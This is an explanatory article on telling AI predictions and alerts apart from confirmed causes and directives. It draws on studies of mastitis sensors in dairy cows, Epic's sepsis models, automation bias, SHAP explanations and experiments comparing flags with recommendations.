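# Predictions and confirmed causes in AI alerts and diagnoses

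## What an AI prediction, alert, diagnosis and recommendation each claim

Hospitals and farms use software that estimates, from routine measurements, whether a patient or an animal is ill or soon will be. When the estimate is high enough, the software notifies someone. For example, a nurse gets a sepsis warning, or a dairy farmer finds a cow's number on a list. The notice is based only on an estimate, but the reader may take it as an established fact about the patient or as an order to treat. Either mistake can do harm, and so can habitually ignoring notices that deserve a look. Telling these mistakes apart requires a few terms, and the example of one cow can introduce most of them.

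### One cow, from sensor to antibiotic

Mastitis is an inflammation of the udder, usually from a bacterial infection. Vets call it clinical when the milk or the udder visibly changes. The Austrian company smaXtec sells a system for detecting it that uses a bolus, a capsule that lies in one of the cow's forestomachs and measures temperature, movement and rumination. According to the manufacturer, software compares the readings with that cow's normal temperature and sends a notice when they differ from it. Pries, Nankemann and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System*, call this notice a "mastitis alert". A farmer who gets one at the morning milking might read it as "she has mastitis" and reach for an antibiotic.

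He made several claims to get there, and each needs its own evidence. The first is only that the cow is warm. A working sensor can establish that if we allow for its position, since a long drink of cold water can lower the reading for three hours or more.

The second claim is the *prediction*, a model's estimate that something is or will be the case, made before any test has settled it. Here the model estimates that the cow has clinical mastitis or is about to develop it. It bases this on how often other cows with similar readings, on similar farms, turned out to have the disease. Nobody has yet looked at this cow's udder. Temperature is also a weak sign of mastitis. Pneumonia and womb infections cause fever too, and hot weather, oestrus and approaching calving all shift body temperature. Most mastitis causes no fever. Under the international classification that Pries and colleagues follow,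 only severe cases affect the whole animal, and milder ones show only in the milk and the udder.

An *alert*, or flag, is a notice that a prediction has crossed a set threshold. It indicates a risk but doesn't recommend an action. It also adds no evidence to the prediction, because someone chose the threshold by deciding how many missed cases to accept in exchange for fewer wasted checks.

A *diagnosis* is a judgement, made by someone answerable for it, about which condition explains the signs. The farmer or vet reaches one by drawing the first milk by hand, looking for flakes and feeling the udder for heat and swelling. Many also use the California Mastitis Test, which quickly gives a rough measure of the cells in the milk. A *confirming step* is a check of this kind that a farm requires between the alert and the treatment. All nine farms that Pries and colleagues followed reported using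 at least one.

A *confirmed cause* is a cause established by evidence independent of the prediction, such as a culture, a laboratory test or a direct examination. A second thermometer would confirm a fever but not its cause. A milk culture can establish which organism is in a cow's milk, but showing that the cow has clinical mastitis also requires an examination. Pries and colleagues cultured milk from each quarter of the udder (a cow has four, each with its own teat) and identified the bacteria that grew. Cultures from seven of the 45 quarters with clinical mastitis grew nothing, while those from 175 of the 355 quarters without it grew bacteria.

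A *recommendation* is an output that names an action and leaves the decision to the user. It needs a different kind of evidence, showing that the action helps animals in this condition. The evidence for the antibiotic is mixed even when the cow does have mastitis. Pries and colleagues cite earlier work in which antibiotics did not help clear udder infections with *E. coli*, one of the most common bacteria among their own clinical cases. They still consider antibiotics justified in severe cases because the cow may die.

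A *directive* is an output worded or built so that the action is expected to follow without further judgement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a related distinction to decide which clinical software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Exempt software may give a clinician options that inform or influence a decision, but it may not replace or direct the clinician's judgement. This test appears in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and the consultancy Hardian Health summarises it in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The FDA's line does not exactly match the one between recommendation and directive, because software can fail the test by naming one diagnosis and no action. The guidance excludes any "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive", as quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH)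 Neighborhood* (2026).

How an output is built can matter as much as its wording. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with one of three aids. The simplest named the fault. Another also listed suitable actions, which the student then carried out. The most automated aid performed the whole repair once the student confirmed the proposed fault and plan. When a single click is enough to act on a prediction, the output comes close to a directive, even if it is mildly worded.

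The mastitis alert named no action. The farmer supplied the antibiotic himself.

### Two errors that can occur separately

The farmer made one error about what is true of the cow, by taking a prediction as a confirmed cause, and another about what he should do, by taking the prediction as an instruction. These errors often occur together, but they don't have to.

If a farmer believes a mastitis alert but decides the case is mild and leaves the cow untreated, entering "mastitis" in her record can still do harm. Antibiotics are less likely to clear an infection in a cow that has already had clinical mastitis more than once in the same lactation, so a vet may weigh that history in deciding whether to treat her. A few unchecked alerts recorded as cases could therefore lead a vet to decide against treating a later infection, even if the cow was healthy at the time of each alert.

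An experiment with a simulated aircraft comes close to showing that people can make the second error without the first, acting on an output they do not take to be certain. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of such studies, describes how 40 students used an aid that told them which buttons to press. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges never were. On six occasions the aid's directive contradicted the gauges or the map. The students followed it on 3.92 of the six on average, and 23% of them followed it every time. They estimated that its directives were accurate only about 82% of the time (the true figure was 94%). This means they did not regard its output in general as settled fact, but the experiment does not show what they believed when they pressed the button. Some may not have looked at the gauges.

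Farm records show a similar gap between diagnosis and treatment. In the German study, 62 alerts were not followed by a diagnosis of clinical mastitis. Of these, 32 led to an anti-inflammatory drug alone, seven led to an antibiotic, with or without an anti-inflammatory, and 23 led to no treatment. Six of the 40 cows diagnosed with clinical mastitis got no antibiotic. A cow's treatment is therefore a poor guide to what the farmer thought was wrong with her. An anti-inflammatory may be sensible for a feverish cow whatever the cause of the fever, and Pries and colleagues point out that early treatment may have prevented some cases from appearing.

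### How often an alert is right

How much to believe an alert depends on its *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of alerts that turn out to be true cases. Three quantities determine the PPV. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags, *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, and the *base rate* is how common the condition is among everything the system screens.

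A system that "catches 70% of mastitis" has a sensitivity of 70%, meaning that it flags 70% of the cows that have mastitis. A farmer could easily mistake this figure for the PPV, the share of flagged cows that have mastitis, and conclude that a flagged cow has a 70% chance of having it. Bayes' rule converts one measure into the other.

Write D for "the cow has mastitis" and A for "the system flags her". The PPV is the probability of D given A, which by definition is

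P(D | A) = P(D and A) / P(A).

A cow is both sick and flagged with probability P(A | D) × P(D), which is the sensitivity times the base rate. That gives the top of the fraction. The bottom covers every flagged cow, so it adds the healthy cows that the system flags by mistake. Their probability is P(A | not D) × P(not D), or (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). Hence

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

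Suppose an imaginary herd of 1,000 cows includes 10 with mastitis, and a system has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. The system flags seven of the 10 sick cows and 99 (10%) of the 990 healthy ones, so seven of the farmer's 106 alerts are right. If 100 cows were sick, the same system would flag 70 of them and 90 healthy cows, so 70 of the 160 alerts would be right.

| | 10 sick cows | 100 sick cows |
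|---|---|---|
| Sick, flagged | 7 | 70 |
| Sick, missed | 3 | 30 |
| Healthy, flagged | 99 | 90 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 891 | 810 |
| PPV | 7/106 = 6.6% | 70/160 = 43.8% |

The same alert from the same device is wrong more than nine times in ten in the first herd and a little over half the time in the second. So a PPV measured on some farms, such as the 39.2% that Pries and colleagues report, may not hold in a herd with more or less disease.

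The alerts in the first herd are still useful. Before an alert, a cow's chance of having mastitis is 1%. The chance rises to 6.6% if she is flagged and falls to 3 in 894, or about 0.3%, if she is not. A flagged cow is therefore roughly 20 times as likely to be ill as an unflagged one, which is ample reason to examine her but hardly a reason to medicate her without an examination.

Real base rates can be far lower than 1%. Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues (2010), in *Sensors and Clinical Mastitis*, put clinical mastitis at about four cases per 10,000 milkings. They say a detection system should have a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of 99%, but none of the published systems they reviewed had met this standard. A system that just met it would produce about three true alerts and 100 false ones in 10,000 milkings, a PPV of 3.1%. For half the alerts to be right at the same base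 rate and sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.97%.

Moving the threshold only partly solves the problem. A stricter threshold raises specificity but lowers sensitivity, so the farmer gets fewer false alerts but misses more sick cows. Hogeveen and colleagues tolerate some false alerts because they expect the herdsman to confirm the mastitis before deciding on treatment. Their reasoning holds only if he does, because a false alert then leads to just an unnecessary check.

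### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

People sometimes accept an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence themselves, a tendency called *automation bias*. The idea comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study of an engine fire, in which 75% of pilots given a faulty automated checklist followed it and shut down the engine that was not burning, compared with 25% of those given a traditional checklist. A later cockpit study, *Automation Bias* by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, gave the classic definition, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier process-control experiments in which 21% and 75% of participants acted on an aid's wrong diagnosis. *Automation bias*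 (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews research from different fields, with a focus on healthcare.

Jovchevski and colleagues add the condition that evidence against the output must have been within the user's reach. They also distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. A farmer who treats a cow for mastitis on the alert alone, without drawing any milk, shows the weak form if the milk would have been normal. A farmer who draws the milk, sees that it is normal and still treats the cow because the system flagged her shows the strong form. Making the milk easier to check might help the first farmer but would do little for the second, who has already seen it.

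*Over-reliance* means following an output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe how a decision compares with the truth, whereas automation bias describes how the person reached the decision. A farmer who never checks alerts has not over-relied when an alert happens to be right, but at a PPV of 6.6% he will soon follow a wrong one.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the two failures misuse and disuse, and they attribute much disuse to false alarms. Designers often choose a threshold without considering the base rate, and users then stop responding to the alerts. In the first imaginary herd, a farmer who has checked 99 healthy cows might understandably skip the next one, but the seven sick cows are on the same list. He also can't always tell at once which alerts were false. Hogeveen and colleagues describe a farmer who checks a cow before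 any signs have appeared, finds nothing and dismisses the alert, although the cow is about to fall ill. Such delays were not rare on the German farms, where 19 of the 40 cows with clinical mastitis were diagnosed only in the four days after the day of milk sampling.

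## Checking what the model predicts and whether it says anything about cause

A PPV depends on what counts as a true case. A farmer can check for clinical mastitis by looking at the milk, but no single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Developers of sepsis software therefore have to choose an entry in the hospital record to count as the sign of sepsis. A hospital should know which entry they chose before it words an alert. It should also know whether the alert comes before staff suspect sepsis, and whether the score estimates current sepsis, future sepsis or the benefit of treatment.

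### What the training label recorded

A prediction model learns from past cases, each with a *label*, the answer the model should reproduce. A *proxy label* records something that tends to accompany the disease, such as a billing code or treatment order, rather than the disease itself.

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model learned from both billing records and clinicians' actions. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped to evaluate the model, explains that Epic counted every case that hospitals had billed as sepsis and set the onset at the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. But hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss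 some cases. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would probably have been labelled as not having it in the training data. A high score was therefore closer to a prediction that a doctor would soon treat the patient for sepsis than to a prediction that the patient would soon have it.

More recent evaluations use Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition from 2016. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counts a patient as a case if her organ function worsens by at least two points on a standard scale around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected if clinicians ordered a culture of a body fluid and gave her at least two doses of antibiotics. This definition is closer to the disease because it requires evidence that organs are failing, but suspected infection is still defined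 by what clinicians did. The culture doesn't have to grow anything, and a patient with sepsis whom nobody treats is not counted as a case.

A model's measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US. Under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, there were 5,832 sepsis cases and the PPV was 11.4%. Under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, there were 2,366 cases and the PPV was 6.8%. Under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition, there were 3,881 cases and the PPV was 5.9%. The patients and their scores were the same in all three comparisons. Wong and colleagues consider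 physician review of the record the standard to aim for and acknowledge that Sepsis-3 labels match it imperfectly.

When the label depends on treatment, an alert can also cause the label that makes it count as correct. Suppose the software flags a patient whose kidneys are failing for reasons unrelated to infection. A doctor sees the flag, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics, and the record now meets the Sepsis-3 definition. Wong and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their accuracy figures, since staff at all their sites were receiving the alerts. They found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the second version replaced the first, which is somewhat reassuring, although the same staff had already been receiving alerts from the first version. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing clinicians the scores.

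### Whether the alert comes before the doctor's suspicion

Singh and his colleagues published their evaluation of version 1 in 2021. They studied 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. One of their measures was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently, and Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

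The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients, about 7% of sepsis cases, whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. The alert could most plausibly have made a difference for these patients.

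Other evaluations of version 1 raised the same doubt about timing. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Kamran and colleagues in which version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, when only scores from before treatment were counted. In a separate evaluation of 145,885 encounters, the median lead time was zero minutes. One likely reason is that version 1 used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order is good evidence of sepsis because doctors order antibiotics for patients who look infected. But a doctor who has placed the order already suspects infection, so an alert that depends on it gives her little new information.

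Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, with version 1 running in the background for comparison. With each threshold set to catch 60% of cases, version 2 had a PPV of 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1.

| | Version 1, Michigan (2021) | Version 2, Wong and colleagues | Version 2, Dutta and colleagues |
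|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital encounters | 38,455 | 227,091 | 198,494 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity at the threshold | 33% | 60% | 82% |
| PPV | 12% | 13–26% | 11% |
| Share of encounters flagged | 18% | about 5–19% | 21% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the Michigan study used a different definition of sepsis and the studies chose their thresholds differently. The range of 5% to 19% follows from the sepsis rates, sensitivities and PPVs that Wong and colleagues report. Version 2 clearly ranks patients better than version 1 did, but most of its alerts are still false. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold, however high, at which more than half were right. They also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

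Version 2 does better on timing too. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis as recognised when a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). Among correctly flagged patients, the median alert came 1.4 hours before that first order at one health system and 7.1 hours before it at another. In the silent test by Dutta and colleagues, accuracy under Sepsis-3 did not fall when they kept only the scores from before the first culture or intravenous antibiotic order. When they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but a summary measure of precision rose.

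All these figures leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if the blood count was not yet available, and they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A sensitivity of 60% among the remaining cases amounts to only about 42% of all sepsis cases, so a nurse in an emergency department would be wrong to take reassurance from the absence of an early alert.

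The 2021 results are still relevant. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used version 2. Vendor figures have also proved optimistic beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools had lower and more variable AUROCs in independent studies than in the company's own. TechTarget reports that the review covered 22 studies and 2.3 million patients. At the time, only one independent test of the updated versions had appeared.

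### Presence, future onset or benefit from treatment

Wong and colleagues discarded every score produced after a patient had met the sepsis criteria, so their figures measure how well the model predicts future onset. They did not test whether it detects sepsis that a patient already has, which is what a nurse would understand from an alert headed "Sepsis detected".

An alert's accuracy depends heavily on how far ahead it is meant to predict. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the same high score can be right about the hospital stay but wrong about the next few hours. For sepsis onset at any time before discharge, Wong and colleagues found one true alert in every four to eight. For onset within 12 hours it was one in 21 to 35, and within four hours one in 24 to 69. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that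 many studies report only the first kind of figure, judging each patient by her highest score. A nurse receives the alert at a particular moment, so she needs to know which period it refers to.

Benefit from treatment is a different quantity altogether. For a patient with characteristics x, it is the difference between two risks:

benefit(x) = P(death if untreated | x) − P(death if treated | x).

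A sepsis score estimates neither of these. A patient with a very high score may gain nothing from antibiotics because her organs are failing for another reason, or gain little more because she is already on the right drug. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the alerts saved lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that points to better outcomes with Epic's model, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of sepsis-related death in hospital fell by 44%. The study identified cases from billing codes, and the hospital may have begun to record milder cases once staff were watching for sepsis. Recording more mild cases would lower the death rate even if the alerts helped nobody.

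### How asthma came to look protective

A model can predict deaths accurately and still be dangerous as a guide to treatment. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's systems, which produced human-readable rules, learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

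Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than others in the data, because hospitals usually put them straight into intensive care and the care worked well. Caruana (2017), a set of lecture slides, adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. Without hospital treatment, their risk of death would have been much higher than average.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die but only 5% of those with asthma, nearly all of whom were in intensive care, and that 25% of the asthmatic patients would have died if sent home. A model that gives an asthmatic patient a 5% risk is right about patients like her who get the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to send her home needs the 25% figure, but the training data contain hardly any patients from whom it could be estimated. If the doctor sends her home because of the 5% figure, the patient loses the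 intensive care that kept the risk that low.

A standard accuracy test would not expose this problem, because asthmatic patients in a new sample from the same hospitals would again have low mortality and the prediction would look correct. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose workings nobody could read. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight. The project still chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had picked up the same pattern, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have repaired the neural networks for asthma as well, but they were more worried about similar patterns that no one had noticed.

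About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 patients from the same project, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same explanation. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded measurement of urea nitrogen, a blood test of kidney function. Doctors probably don't order the test for people who look well, so its absence predicts survival without helping to cause it.

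Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Either change makes the model safer, but neither shows how many asthmatic patients would die if they were sent home. A trial that sent some of them home at random could measure this, but it would be unethical. The model's readability helped because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. With a less familiar condition, a reader might see the same downward line and conclude that the condition protects people. Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to interpret a readable model causally, although it is still based on correlation and some of its curves would change if it were retrained with different inputs.

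### What a SHAP chart explains

Software often displays a score along with the inputs that contributed most to it. Such a list is called a *feature attribution*, and one widely used method for producing it is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP divides a single prediction among the inputs so that the parts add up to the whole:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ.

Here f(x) is this patient's score, φ₀ is the model's average score, and each other φ is one input's contribution. To calculate an input's contribution, we start with all the patient's values hidden, reveal them one at a time, and record how much the expected score changes when we reveal that input. We then average that change over every possible order of revealing the inputs.

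Suppose a sepsis model gives an average score of 5, and one patient scores 40. A chart of what raised her score might show +8 for her temperature, +12 for her heart rate and +15 for an antibiotic order (5 + 8 + 12 + 15 = 40). The antibiotic order contributed most to the score, but it did not make her ill, and cancelling it would not make her safer. A doctor most likely ordered the drug because she already looked infected.

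*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings of this kind from published applied papers. One is to read an input's contribution, φ, as how much the prediction would change if the input rose by one unit. This is wrong even as a description of the model's score, because φ compares the patient's actual value with an average and is not a slope. No standard attribution method supports a claim about causes in the world without strong assumptions about how the data arose. Anyone making such a claim has to supply and defend a separate causal model.

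SHAP does have a legitimate causal interpretation, which is part of the confusion. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that the calculation should treat each input as set by intervention, without inferring the hidden inputs from the revealed ones. But the intervention is on the numbers that enter the model, so the method finds causes of the score. It could find causes of the illness only if the model itself represented how the illness arises.

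The ranking can also mislead. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (2022) explains that adding inputs that depend on another input can lower that input's rank and make it seem less important. If a sepsis model receives both a patient's heart rate and a warning score calculated partly from it, the explanation may split the importance between them. A doctor who looks only at the top three bars could then overlook the heart rate. The same paper suggests that people easily read these explanations as causal because they have the form of a causal statement: "Because X had this value, the result was Y."

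### How people read these explanations

The clearest experimental evidence concerns *counterfactual explanations*, which describe what would have had to be different for the model to give another result. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ran two experiments with 364 lay people in total. In the first, people who saw such explanations became more likely to believe that the model's inputs were real-world causes. In the second, telling participants that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causal, weakened the effect. A hospital could add a similar statement at almost no cost, but it might not work as well on a busy ward or with a SHAP chart.

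An explanation may have this effect even when no AI is involved. In *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, the researchers randomised which version of a quiz question students saw in an online data analysis course. Some students read only that a study had found an association, and others also read an explanation for it. The explanation made students more likely to think the study had shown causation.

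*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested a wider range of errors with 200 people online. Participants read about a model, such as one that predicts diabetes risk, and saw an anonymous person's data, the prediction and one of four types of explanation. They then answered questions about what the explanation included and what it left out. Feature importance was among the easiest types to understand, but also among those that led people to infer things it did not contain. A designer who asks users only whether an explanation is clear would therefore miss these unsupported inferences.

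Smaller studies give examples of these mistaken inferences. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants took the sign and size of an input's contribution as evidence of which way someone should change that input. On a sepsis chart, that would mean reading "+15 for the antibiotic order" as a reason to stop the antibiotic. *EUCA* (2021) reports that all its participants found feature attributions intuitive and that some assumed the attributions were causal. These studies show that people make the error, but they are too small to measure how common it is.

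*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that gave counsellors at a public employment service a model predicting which job seekers would stay unemployed for a long time. One group also received SHAP explanations. Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation displayed an input about which they already held a conflicting belief. Wan and colleagues think the display drew attention to that input and away from other relevant ones, so counsellors gave it too much causal weight. This is plausible, but the display could also have just distracted them. None of these studies tested hospital staff with a sepsis score.

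### A template, filled in for sepsis

A hospital can put the answers in a short table before anyone drafts the alert. The example uses figures that Wong and colleagues report for Oregon Health & Science University, where a threshold of 29 caught 60% of the cases. Another hospital would need its own figures, because the threshold for the same sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 elsewhere.

| What the alert establishes | What it leaves open | What would settle it |
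|---|---|---|
| The patient's score has passed 29. About 26 in 100 patients flagged at this threshold later meet the Sepsis-3 criteria during their stay. | Whether she is one of the 26, and when | A physician's review of her examination, cultures and organ function, repeated as results arrive |
| Her record resembles those of past patients with the sepsis label. | Whether an infection explains her condition, and which organism is responsible | Examination, imaging and cultures from the likely site. A culture that grows nothing does not rule out infection. |
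| The score passed the threshold at a known time. | Whether her doctors already suspected sepsis | The times of her first culture, lactate and antibiotic orders |
| The inputs on the explanation chart raised her score. | Whether any of them contributed to her illness | Clinical evidence about that factor, independent of the model |
| Nothing about the effect of treatment. | Whether antibiotics would help her | Evidence of a bacterial infection, and trials of the treatment in patients like her |

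## Choosing between a flag, a list of options and a recommendation

Once a hospital has worked out what its model predicts, it has to decide whether the screen should show a flag that names only a risk, a list of possible actions, or a single recommended action. Designers who worry about automation bias often avoid the single recommendation, because a clinician who has to choose the action might think harder about the patient. The results of two experiments seem to conflict. In an experiment on emergency calls, flags protected people from a biased model, but recommendations did not. In an experiment on sepsis treatment, physicians made their best decisions with a single recommendation.

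### Flags and recommendations on a crisis line

For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the US and Canada and 516 non-experts from social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. They varied the man's race and religion at random, so the same call could describe a white man to one participant and an African-American man to another.

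One group decided without AI. The other four saw the output of a language model, which was unbiased for two groups and biased for the other two. The researchers had deliberately biased the model by training it further on 2,000 short sentences, after which it suggested the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. One group in each pair saw recommendations, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", and the other saw flags, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model suggested medical help, the recommendation groups saw a recommendation for it and the flag groups saw no flag.

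Adam and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides the odds in one situation by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. With biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. The ratios for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72. With biased flags, none of the four ratios differed significantly from 1.

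A second analysis measured how strongly the output influenced people. The table gives the odds of calling the police when the output pointed toward calling them, compared with when it did not, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
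| Non-experts | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

Suppose a clinician would call the police for 30% of the men when the output does not suggest doing so. An odds ratio of 2.82 would raise this to about 55%, while a ratio of 0.87 would lower it slightly, to about 27%.

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left people enough leeway to correct the model's mistakes. But flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model, from 2.74 to 1.57 among clinicians and from 2.87 to 1.18 among non-experts. The non-experts seem to have disregarded the flags from both models, which protected them from the biased model but lost them the benefit of the unbiased one. The clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's. The researchers suggest this was because the biased model pointed to the police more often overall, which clinicians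 may have found unreasonable. If so, they may have noticed too many flags without being able to tell which ones were wrong.

Flags clearly reduced the biased model's influence, since the intervals for following it do not overlap between the two formats. It is less certain that flags removed the racial disparity, because a significant disparity in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ. A rough comparison of the published intervals suggests a real difference between the formats for Muslim men, but for African-American men the difference could be due to chance.

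The two formats differ in content as well as tone. "You should call for police help" names an action, while "flagged for risk of violence" describes a risk, and the participant has to work out from the instructions that it calls for the police. The recommendation groups also saw advice to send medical help on the remaining calls, where the flag groups saw nothing. That advice may have steered people away from the police and so widened the gap in the table. A designer therefore can't tell from the experiment how a more gently worded recommendation would have done. The experiment also measured whether people followed the model and treated groups equally, not whether they made the right decision about each man.

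### Three kinds of sepsis advice

In the October 2026 preprint *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues measured the quality of decisions. Their software advises on fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It finds the 100 past records most similar to the patient's, groups them by which of 12 treatment plans the patients received, and favours the plan with the lowest death rate. This method can have the same problem as the pneumonia model that made asthma look protective. Doctors may give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients, which would make the treatment look dangerous. Comparing patients with similar severity scores reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

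The researchers first tested the software on the records of 6,928 past patients. They estimated that its plans would have led to better outcomes overall than the doctors' decisions. In some kinds of complex case the advantage disappeared. For patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, for example, estimated outcomes were better under the doctors' decisions, though not significantly. This is awkward because clinicians had said in earlier research that they most wanted help with complex cases.

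The experiment therefore used six complex cases, all adapted from real patients. Each of the 228 participants, all critical care physicians in the US, treated four to six of the cases, choosing from 14 to 16 plans per case. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also treated one case without advice, for comparison. Five sepsis experts had rated every plan without seeing the software's output, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

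| Format | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | not applicable |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

In the main analysis, the only significant difference between formats was between the recommended treatment and the options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002). The recommended treatment did not do significantly better than the options to consider (p = 0.14). No format differed significantly from no advice, though the recommended treatment came closest (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). The preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, gave the same pattern with a smaller effect.

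One supplementary analysis did favour the recommended treatment over no advice (p = 0.008). It counted "good enough" choices as well as optimal ones and adjusted for the quality of the advice. Because it was one of several alternative analyses, its result justifies another trial but isn't firm. The trial supports telling physicians what to do over telling them what to avoid, but it doesn't establish that any of the three formats was better than no advice.

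The recommendation was also milder than the one on the crisis line. It was worded as a treatment plan "you may want to consider", with a note that similar patients who received it had the lowest risk of death. None of the three formats was a flag, since each named at least one treatment.

### How physicians adapted poor advice

Much of the gap between 56.3% and 31.8% exists because physicians usually did not follow the recommendation, so the gap alone does not show that they recognised bad advice. They chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, so some physicians who received it probably over-relied on it.

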